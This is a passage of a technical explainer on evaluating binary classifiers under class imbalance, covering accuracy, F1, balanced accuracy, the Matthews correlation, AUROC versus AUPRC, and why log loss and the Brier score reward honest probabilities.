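# Log loss and calibration alongside accuracy when evaluating binary classifiers on imbalanced data

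## What do accuracy, F1 and log loss measure?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, as a spam filter does with messages. In most of the examples below, the classes are accept (positive) and reject (negative). Either a programmer accepts or rejects a line of code suggested by an AI tool, or a conference accepts or rejects a paper.

Most classifiers reach the label in two steps. They first produce a number for each case, ideally the probability that the case is an accept. They then compare that number with a decision threshold, labelling the case accept if the number is at or above the threshold and reject if it is below. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, likens the first step to asking how likely rain is tomorrow and the second to deciding whether to take an umbrella.

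The threshold is a choice, and 0.5 is only the usual default, according to scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for it, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. Raising the threshold to 50% would change many of the labels without changing the probabilities.

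### Measures computed from the labels

Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 cases, of which 100 are true accepts. The prevalence, written π, is the share of true accepts, here 10%. The counts below are invented.

| | Model calls accept | Model calls reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True accept** | 60 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| **True reject** | 20 (false positives, FP) | 880 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |
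| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

This is a confusion matrix. Some authors put the true classes in the columns instead of the rows, so it helps to check the axes before copying a number from one. Every measure in the next table comes from the four inner cells.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 940/1,000 = 94% |
| Accept recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60/100 = 60% |
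| Accept precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60/80 = 75% |
| Reject recall | TN / (TN + FP) | 880/900 = 97.8% |
| Reject precision | TN / (TN + FN) | 880/920 = 95.7% |
| Accept F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120/180 = 0.67 |
| Reject F1 | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 1,760/1,820 = 0.97 |

Recall and precision have the same numerator but different denominators. Recall is the fraction of true accepts that the model labels accept, and precision is the fraction of the model's accept labels that are correct. If there are 100 true accepts and the model labels 80 cases accept, 60 of them correctly, recall is 60/100 and precision is 60/80. Medical papers call accept recall sensitivity, reject recall specificity, and the two precisions the positive and negative predictive values.

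F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class, 2PR/(P + R). When the two are close, as here, F1 is almost the same as their ordinary average (0.667 against 0.675). When they are far apart, F1 stays near the smaller one. For example, a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% give an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.55. The formula for accept F1 does not include true negatives, so the 880 in the table could be 8,800 and accept F1 would still be 0.67.

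F1 therefore has a different value for each class, and readers can't tell which value a paper reports unless it names the class. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, Van Calster and colleagues count 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. They report an F1 of 0.82 with malignant as the positive class. The same counts give an F1 of 0.76 if benign is the positive class.

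scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* describes three ways of averaging F1 over the classes, all common in published results. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the class values, which is 0.82 for the 1,000 cases above. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the true cases, which gives 0.94. Micro-F1 pools the counts of both classes before dividing, which makes it equal to accuracy, also 0.94. The same 1,000 predictions can therefore have an F1 of 0.67, 0.82, 0.94 or 0.97, depending on which version is used.

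### Measures computed from the probabilities

None of the figures so far needs the probability once the label exists. Log loss does. For a single case it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and the log loss of a test set is the average over its cases:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\bigr]$$

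Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of accept for case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the case was an accept and 0 if it was a reject. For each case, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero. Lower log loss is better, and a perfect score is zero. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. Log loss is also called binary cross-entropy, logistic loss and negative log-likelihood, though some authors define the last as a sum over cases, not an average.

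The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and again lower is better. Its inventor, Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his version was twice as large. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten rain forecasts at 0.19, which would be 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both versions are still in use, and scikit-learn lets users choose between them.

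Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The five predictions below, also invented, show how each score penalizes individual mistakes. The labels use a threshold of 0.5.

| Case | Probability of accept | Label | Truth | Log loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
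| A | 0.99 | accept | accept | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.60 | accept | accept | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.40 | reject | accept | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.10 | reject | reject | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.98 | accept | reject | 3.91 | 0.96 |
| **Average** | | | | **1.09** | **0.30** |

Accuracy counts cases C and E equally as errors, so with three of the five labels right, it is 60%. E's log loss is more than four times C's, because the model assigned the true label a probability of 0.02 in E and 0.40 in C. E accounts for 72% of the total log loss across the five cases. E's Brier score is 2.7 times C's and makes up 64% of the total.

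If the model had given case E a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.98, the predicted label would still be wrong and accuracy would still be 60%. Average log loss would fall from 1.09 to 0.49, and the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18.

The two scores differ more as a wrong prediction becomes more confident. If the model had predicted 0.998 for case E, the squared error would have risen only from 0.96 to just under 1, its maximum, while the log loss would have risen from 3.91 to 6.21. Each further tenfold cut in the probability assigned to the true class adds another 2.30 nats (the natural logarithm of 10). Log loss therefore has no upper limit, and it is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs.

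A prediction of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69 nats and a squared error of 0.25 whichever outcome occurs, so these values are useful reference points for reading average losses. Undoing the logarithm turns an average log loss back into a probability. For the model above, $e^{-1.09}$ is about 0.34, so it gave the actual outcomes a probability of 0.34 on average. This average is a geometric mean, which multiplies the values together and takes a root, so one very small probability can lower it a lot.

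### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of the cases that a model puts at 20% should turn out to be accepts. It is a property of groups of predictions, since a single case is either an accept or not. Brier compared predicted probabilities with observed frequencies for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

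The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ordering gives 1, and scores unrelated to the truth give 0.5. The five predictions above contain three accepts and two rejects, which form six accept-reject pairs. The accept has the higher score in four of them, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

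### What each measure depends on

Two adjustments to the five predictions show how these measures differ. The first moves every probability halfway towards 0.5, so that 0.98 becomes 0.74 and 0.10 becomes 0.30. This changes neither the predicted labels nor the ordering. The second divides every probability by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues do to show what AUROC doesn't measure. This preserves the ordering but moves every case below the threshold, so the model now classifies them all as rejects.

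| Measure | As given | Halfway to 0.5 | Divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Accept F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Log loss | 1.09 | 0.68 | 3.05 |
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 change only when a predicted label changes. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it stays the same unless that order changes. Log loss, the Brier score and calibration checks depend on the probabilities themselves.

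This three-way division is standard. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) use it in *LxCIM* to organize the field, and note that measures of the first kind treat a mistake at a score of 0.51 the same as one at 0.90. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) lists accuracy as a typical member of one family, AUROC of another, and the Brier score and log loss of the third. It cites an earlier taxonomy that derived the same three families from the correlations among more than a dozen measures.

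The metrics also differ in what a researcher must save from an experiment. Accuracy and F1 require only hard labels, meaning accept or reject answers without probabilities. AUROC requires a score for every case, on any scale, and must be computed on the whole test set because a case's rank depends on the other cases. Log loss and the Brier score require predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but both are averages over cases, so a researcher can score each case separately and average the results later.

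### How often researchers report each one

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) counts which measures appear in 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024: ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning; FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing; and CHIL, which covers machine learning in health care. The percentages refer only to the papers that involve a binary classifier.

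Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, where 55.8% of the relevant papers reported it, and at FAccT, where 61.3% did. At CHIL, a health research conference, 78.8% of papers reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. F1 stayed below 25% at all three conferences. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%.

Flores and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku to search the text of each paper for a fixed list of measures. They then used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recheck the papers that Haiku had flagged as containing binary classifiers, and this confirmed the pattern. They also checked a handful of papers by hand. They found that the reporting of accuracy and AUROC was good, but that the reporting of precision and recall was sometimes a matter of judgement, since a paper may mention both only in passing while describing a curve.

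A handful of papers is too few to estimate the count's error rate, so the decimals deserve little weight. However, misreading would have to be very common to close the gap between more than half and less than one in twenty. The low figure for log loss covers only its use in evaluation. Flores and colleagues note that researchers routinely train classifiers by minimising log loss, then choose the final model using a measure with a fixed threshold. Software defaults may encourage this, since the built-in score for most scikit-learn classifiers is accuracy.

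## Why does a high accuracy say little when one class is rare?

Accuracy is a weighted average of the two recalls, and the weights are the shares of the two classes. A test set of $N$ cases contains $\pi N$ true accepts, and the model labels a fraction of them correctly equal to its accept recall. It also contains $(1-\pi)N$ true rejects, and there the fraction is the reject recall. Adding the two counts of correct labels and dividing by $N$ gives:

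$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{accept recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{reject recall}$$

For the 1,000 cases in the previous section, accuracy is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.978 = 0.94. The accepts contribute only 6 of those 94 percentage points. A model that always predicts reject has an accept recall of 0 and a reject recall of 1, so its accuracy is $1-\pi$. That is 90% for the same 1,000 cases, and it would be 99% if only one case in a hundred were an accept.

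Accuracy should therefore be compared with $1-\pi$, the accuracy of always answering reject, rather than with zero or 50%. Compared with that baseline, a model gains one correct label for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. It is more accurate only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, meaning its accept precision is above 50%. Many useful models don't meet that condition. In screening for a rare disease, for example, it may be worthwhile to follow up ten alarms to find one case.

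Researchers sometimes forget to compare a classifier's accuracy with that of always predicting the more common class. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, the statistician Frank Harrell describes an analysis with a claimed accuracy of 0.97 on data where 98% of cases had the same outcome.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known example is from 1884. Sergeant John Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day, from March to May, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

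| | Finley forecast a tornado | Finley forecast no tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado** | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| **No tornado** | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |
| **Total** | 100 | 2,703 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published them, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that Finley would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% of the time, if he had always forecast "no tornado". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, gives the same counts and adds that Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred.

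Never forecasting a tornado gets 44 more answers right than Finley did, because it avoids his 72 false alarms but loses his 28 hits. Murphy's monthly breakdown contains an exception, the eight-hour forecasts for May. Finley forecast ten tornadoes and eight occurred, a precision of 80%. Because his hits outnumbered his false alarms, he was more accurate than the constant forecast, at 98.6% against 97.5%.

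Over the whole period, Finley correctly predicted 55% of the tornadoes, while a constant forecast of "no tornado" would have predicted none. Few people would prefer the constant forecast as a warning system, even though its accuracy is higher.

### Random forests on credit and marketing data

The same problem appears in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, where Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, on two public datasets. One records whether 30,000 credit card clients defaulted, and the other whether 45,211 bank clients responded to a marketing campaign. The results are averages over five train-and-test splits.

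| | Credit default | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.815 | 0.903 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.385 | 0.446 |
| AUROC | 0.757 | 0.916 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.523 | 0.586 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0.

In the public versions of these datasets, about 22% of the credit clients defaulted and about 12% of the bank's clients said yes, so always answering no would be right about 78% and 88% of the time. The random forests improved on this by roughly four and two percentage points. That comparison is more informative than the drop Liu and colleagues emphasize, from an accuracy of 0.903 to a Matthews correlation of 0.446, because the two measures have different scales, and a model that has learned nothing can reach 0.88 on the first but not 0.446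 on the second.

### What happens to precision and F1

F1 is a common replacement for accuracy on imbalanced data, but it depends on which class the researcher calls positive. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification*, stress that this choice is only a convention. Gilbert encountered this problem in 1884, when he proposed dividing the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both. This ratio always ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. Finley's ratio was 0.228 with tornado as the event and 0.966 with "no tornado" as the event, corresponding to F1 values of 0.37 and 0.98.

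F1 also has baselines of its own. A model that answers accept every time has an accept recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its accept F1 is:

$$\frac{2 \times \pi \times 1}{\pi + 1} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Swapping the classes gives the reject F1 of always answering reject, $2(1-\pi)/(2-\pi)$, which is close to 1 when accepts are rare.

Precision changes with prevalence even when the model treats each class exactly as before:

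$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{accept recall}}{\pi \times \text{accept recall} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{reject recall})}$$

Take a model with an accept recall of 80% and a reject recall of 90%, and test it at three prevalences.

| | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.899 |
| Accuracy of always reject | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Accept precision | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
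| Accept F1 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Accept F1 of always accept | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reject F1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Reject F1 of always reject | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 cases include 100 accepts, and the model finds 80 of them. It also labels 990 of the 9,900 rejects as accepts, so only 80 of its 1,070 accept labels are right. As prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, accuracy and reject F1 rise while accept F1 drops from 0.84 to 0.14. At 10% and at 1%, always answering reject scores higher than the model on both accuracy and reject F1.

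An accept F1 of 0.14 is a poor result in one sense, since anyone acting on the accept labels would be wrong 13 times out of 14. It says nothing about whether the model got worse at telling the classes apart, which here it did not. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, separate the two by recomputing precision at a fixed reference prevalence $\pi_0$:

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}$$

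With the 80 true positives and 990 false positives above and a reference of 50%, this gives 80/90, or 0.89, the same as in the first column. Siblini and colleagues call this adjustment "calibration", but it is unrelated to the calibration of predicted probabilities.

F1 can also fail as a compromise between precision and recall. Piérard and colleagues, drawing on their earlier work, report that it sometimes ranks a set of classifiers exactly as precision alone or recall alone would.

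### Recall, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

The simplest fix is to report recall for each class. Each recall is calculated within a single class, so it doesn't change with the class mix, and a model that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for one class and 0 for the other. But the two recalls don't show which model is better when one has higher accept recall and the other has higher reject recall. Both also depend on the threshold. Harrell calls them one-sided versions of accuracy, so they are discontinuous in the same way, because moving a probability from just below the threshold to just above it changes the count of correct predictions by one.

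Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, or what accuracy would be if half the cases were accepts. Always answering reject scores 0.5, and so does always answering accept. In 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce applied an equivalent measure to Finley's forecasts. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley gave a false alarm, which came to 0.523. Statisticians now call this measure Youden's index, after a 1950 paper. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so Finley's balanced accuracy was 0.761.

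*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for using balanced accuracy to evaluate LLM judges, which are language models that label the outputs of other models. It compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violate a policy. The Matthews correlations and the last column below follow from the paper's counts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
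| Recall on violations | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Recall on other responses | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| F1 for violations | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0 |

Collot and colleagues argue that judge A is the better choice, although judge B has the higher accuracy and F1. They want to compare how often different models violate the policy. The difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by the judge's Youden's index. For a true difference of ten percentage points, judge A would measure 6.1 points on average and judge B 4.9.

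The argument is sound but leaves out sampling error, which is larger when a measured rate is nearer 50%. Judge A flags 19.6% of the responses and judge B flags 11.6%. Near this prevalence, judge A's measured difference is about 25% larger than judge B's, but its sampling error is also about 24% larger, so the two judges would detect a difference about equally well with the same number of responses.

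Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew both error rates of every judge uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. The margins could be quite different among judges good enough to use.

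Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the rarer class. At 1% prevalence, missing one accept lowers it as much as 99 false alarms do. Van Calster and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's index likewise assumes that the two recalls matter equally, and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, that means labelling a case accept once its probability reaches 1%. The worked model above still has a balanced accuracy of 0.85 at 1% prevalence, even though 93% of its accept labels are wrong.

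The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, with the row and column totals in the denominator:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{true accepts}\times\text{true rejects}\times\text{accept labels}\times\text{reject labels}}}$$

For Finley it is 0.377. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed its square in 1885 and obtained 0.142. It treats the two classes symmetrically, and by convention its value for a constant answer is 0, since the formula then gives 0/0. Writing $J$ for Youden's index and $q$ for the share of cases that the model labels accept, the same quantity is:

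$$\text{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This form explains the last row of the earlier table. With both recalls fixed, $J$ stays at 0.7. As accepts become rarer, π shrinks but false alarms keep $q$ near 10%, so the correlation falls. At a prevalence of 0.1% it would be 0.07. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations, where most values on highly imbalanced data fell between −0.1 and 0.1 even when accuracy was high. A low Matthews correlation on very rare events may mainly reflect false alarms among a very large negative class.

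The square root also explains why the two judges get the same score. At a fixed prevalence, the Matthews correlation is proportional to the size of the measured difference divided by its sampling error. However, the correlation doesn't account for the consequences of an error. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to screen papers for systematic reviews, recommends the measure because it uses all four cells, but adds a weighted version because missing a relevant paper is worse than reading an irrelevant one.

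*FILM* (2025) reports that eight common measures, including balanced accuracy, AUROC and the Matthews correlation, all show some bias that depends on the size of the minority class. Balanced accuracy can change only if the recall for at least one class changes. The recalls probably change because a model trained on few accepts learns less about them.

All of these measures use labels assigned at one threshold. Canay (2026) notes in *SoftMCC* that changing the threshold can change both a model's Matthews correlation and which model scores highest. Canay's alternative replaces the four confusion-matrix counts with sums of predicted probabilities, so an actual accept with a predicted probability of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the true positives and 0.3 to the false negatives. Across 18 imbalanced settings, this gave the most stable rankings of candidate models from one data split to the next, but the models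 it selected did no better on test data than those selected by other measures.

### Does AUROC mislead when one class is rare?

Curves show a classifier's performance at every threshold, which avoids having to choose one. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots accept recall against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus reject recall, and AUROC is the area under it. The precision-recall curve plots precision against accept recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC equal to the prevalence.

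Many researchers hold that AUROC overstates a model's performance when accepts are rare. The false positive rate divides the false positives by the number of true rejects. With 100 accepts and 9,900 rejects, a model might have an accept recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot. But that 1% is 99 false positives, so more than half of the model's accept labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues make this argument, as does *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026), which rejects AUROC for tasks where the proportion of false detections must stay low. *VAE-Inf* (2026), whose test data include card transactions with 0.17% fraud, warns that the abundant normal cases may dominate AUROC.

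Van Calster and colleagues disagree: "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading." AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two classes, and they see no reason for it to reflect precision or the cost of errors as well. They argue that AUPRC is usually lower under imbalance because it measures something else, not because AUROC overestimates performance. They also object that AUPRC does not directly use true negatives, which in medicine are patients spared an unnecessary treatment. They accept that even a very high AUROC does not show that a model is useful, but say this is just as true with balanced classes.

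Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that class imbalance inflates AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Richardson and colleagues trace the popular advice to prefer AUPRC for imbalanced data to an aside in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who gave an intuition for it but no experiment.

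Richardson and colleagues also give figures that show why critics worry about the ROC curve. At the same point on the curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They reply that the curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the true and false positive rates. That is true for a point on the curve, but a reader who has only the AUROC can't do the calculation.

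Comparing models on a single test set is a different matter, because the prevalence is then the same for all of them. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out what separates the two areas in that case. Take the score of each true accept in turn as the threshold $t$, and find the false positive rate (FPR) there. Then:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{FPR}(t)\bigr]$$

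$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the true accepts. AUROC uses a plain average of the false positive rates, while AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. The same false positive rate therefore has 50 times as much weight at a threshold that 1% of cases exceed as at one that half exceed.

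McDermott and colleagues consider swapping a negative example with the positive example ranked immediately below it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top. They conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive class is. AUPRC suits a laboratory that will test only the few most promising molecules. AUROC suits cancer screening, where the most harmful mistakes are cancers given low scores, and general comparisons where nobody yet knows how the model will be used.

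Choosing models by AUPRC may also be unfair. If accepts are more common in one group of people, the top of the ranking contains more of that group, so its predictions tend to improve first. The paper's simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1% showed this effect clearly, but results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

The claim that AUPRC is simply better for imbalanced data is poorly supported in the literature. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

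Some of the critics' case still holds. Siblini and colleagues object that AUROC gives false positives too little weight when each false alarm wastes someone's time, and the formulas above show that they are right whenever people act only on the top-scored cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier, whose 2015 paper critics often cite, showed that two models can have the same AUROC even though one is much better at the top of the ranking. Richardson and colleagues address this by measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%, which distinguishes such models and still doesn't vary with prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues reject this measure too, because the cut-off isn't based on the costs of the decision.

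The disagreement matters more as classes become less balanced. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of about 600 datasets, most of them fairly balanced, and found that even the two measures that agreed least had an average rank correlation of 0.81. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many pairs of measures often disagreed about the best model. That is a small sample, but the pattern is expected given the different weights.

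Like AUROC, AUPRC depends only on the order of the cases, so neither area is a check on the probabilities.

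## Why does log loss reward honest probabilities?

Suppose a case has a true probability $p$ of being an accept, and a forecaster reports the probability $q$. The log loss is $-\ln q$ for an accept and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a reject, so its expected value is:

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The forecaster can choose $q$ but not $p$. The best choice is $q = p$, and one derivative proves it:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{1-p}{1-q} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

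The denominator is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above. Expected log loss therefore falls as the reported probability $q$ rises to the true probability $p$, then increases. Its only minimum is at $q = p$, which makes log loss strictly proper.

Even the true probability has a cost, because the outcome is uncertain. That cost is $L(p)$, the entropy of the outcome. The excess cost of reporting $q$ instead is:

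$$L(q) - L(p) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise.

Because a classifier has no beliefs, "honest" here means that its prediction for a case equals the true probability, which is the share of accepts among all cases with the same inputs. Log loss is an average over cases, and its expected value is lowest when every prediction equals that share. This is also why software can train classifiers by minimising log loss.

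### What a wrong report costs

The same method works for the Brier score. Its expected value, $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, rearranges to $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. The first term doesn't depend on the reported probability $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper too. The next table gives the expected scores when the true probability is 0.3.

| Report | Expected log loss | Excess | Expected Brier score | Excess | Expected accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
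|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 30% |
| **0.3** | **0.611** | **0** | **0.210** | **0** | **70%** |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.294 | 0.084 | 70% |
| 0.001 | 2.073 | 1.462 | 0.299 | 0.089 | 70% |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.300 | 0.090 | 70% |

Accuracy is the same for all reported probabilities below 0.5, because they all lead to the label "reject". It differs at 0.5 only because 0.5 reaches the threshold and changes the label.

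If the true probability is 0.3, predictions of 0.1 and 0.5 are equally far from it and have the same expected Brier score. With log loss, the expected penalty above the minimum is almost twice as large for 0.1, which is too confident, as for 0.5, which is too cautious. Lowering the prediction from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 0.005 to the expected Brier score but 0.684 to the expected log loss.

These are expected values, and an exaggerated report often has the lower loss on a single case. A forecaster who reports 0.01 here has a lower log loss than an honest one 70% of the time, by 0.35 nats. The other 30% of the time, the exaggerator's loss is higher by 3.40 nats. Over a short run of cases, the exaggerator can therefore have the lower average loss.

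Some natural-looking scores don't reward honest probabilities. If the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected absolute difference between report and outcome is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, which is $0.3 + 0.4q$ when $p = 0.3$. It is lowest at $q = 0$, and the same is true for any $p$ below 0.5, so a forecaster scored this way would do best to round every probability below 0.5 down to zero.

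A strictly proper score gives the true probabilities the best expected score, but being strictly proper doesn't determine how it ranks wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues simulated data in which they knew everyone's true probability. They drew 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 30%, and compared the scores of the true probabilities with those of ten distorted versions. One version roughly doubled everyone's odds, and another squared them, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

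| | True probabilities | Odds roughly doubled | Odds squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.605 |
| Brier score | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

The true probabilities score best on both measures. The two distorted versions swap ranks between the measures because log loss penalizes the overconfidence caused by squaring the odds more heavily than the other score does.

### Where the idea came from

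Brier proposed his score to give forecasters no reason for "hedging" or "playing the system". A forecaster who has studied how a verification score works might otherwise forecast whatever scores best instead of what he thinks will happen.

Brier's own example also uses a probability of 0.3. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell them apart would do best to forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time. That scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, while forecasting 0.2 every time scores 0.44. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time, the equivalent of a model that always answers "reject", scores 0.60.

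*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Good's paper is also the usual reference for log loss. Researchers in meteorology, economics and psychology developed the approach in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), and it became a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

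Gneiting and Raftery (2007) give a general description of all proper scores, which can be shown on a simple graph when there are two classes. For a fixed report $q$, the expected loss plotted against the true probability $p$ is a straight line, because $p$ only weights the losses for the two outcomes. If the lines for all possible reports are drawn together, their lower edge shows the smallest possible expected loss at each $p$.

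For a proper score, the line for each report $q$ touches this lower edge at $p = q$. The score is strictly proper if the edge curves everywhere, so that each line touches it at only one point. The edge is the entropy curve for log loss and the parabola $p(1-p)$ for the Brier score. The vertical gap between the line and the edge is the extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$.

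If the true probability of the positive class is $p$, the lowest expected error rate at a threshold of 0.5 is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Every reported probability below 0.5 leads to the same negative prediction, which has an expected error rate of $p$. When $p$ is below 0.5, all these reports therefore tie for the lowest expected error rate, even those far from $p$.

### Regret and cost ratios

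Strict properness explains why a forecaster should report the true probability, but not why small differences between probabilities matter. They matter because people use probabilities to make decisions in which one kind of error does more harm than the other. Flores and colleagues build on a model that A. Angstrom introduced in 1922 to study weather warnings.

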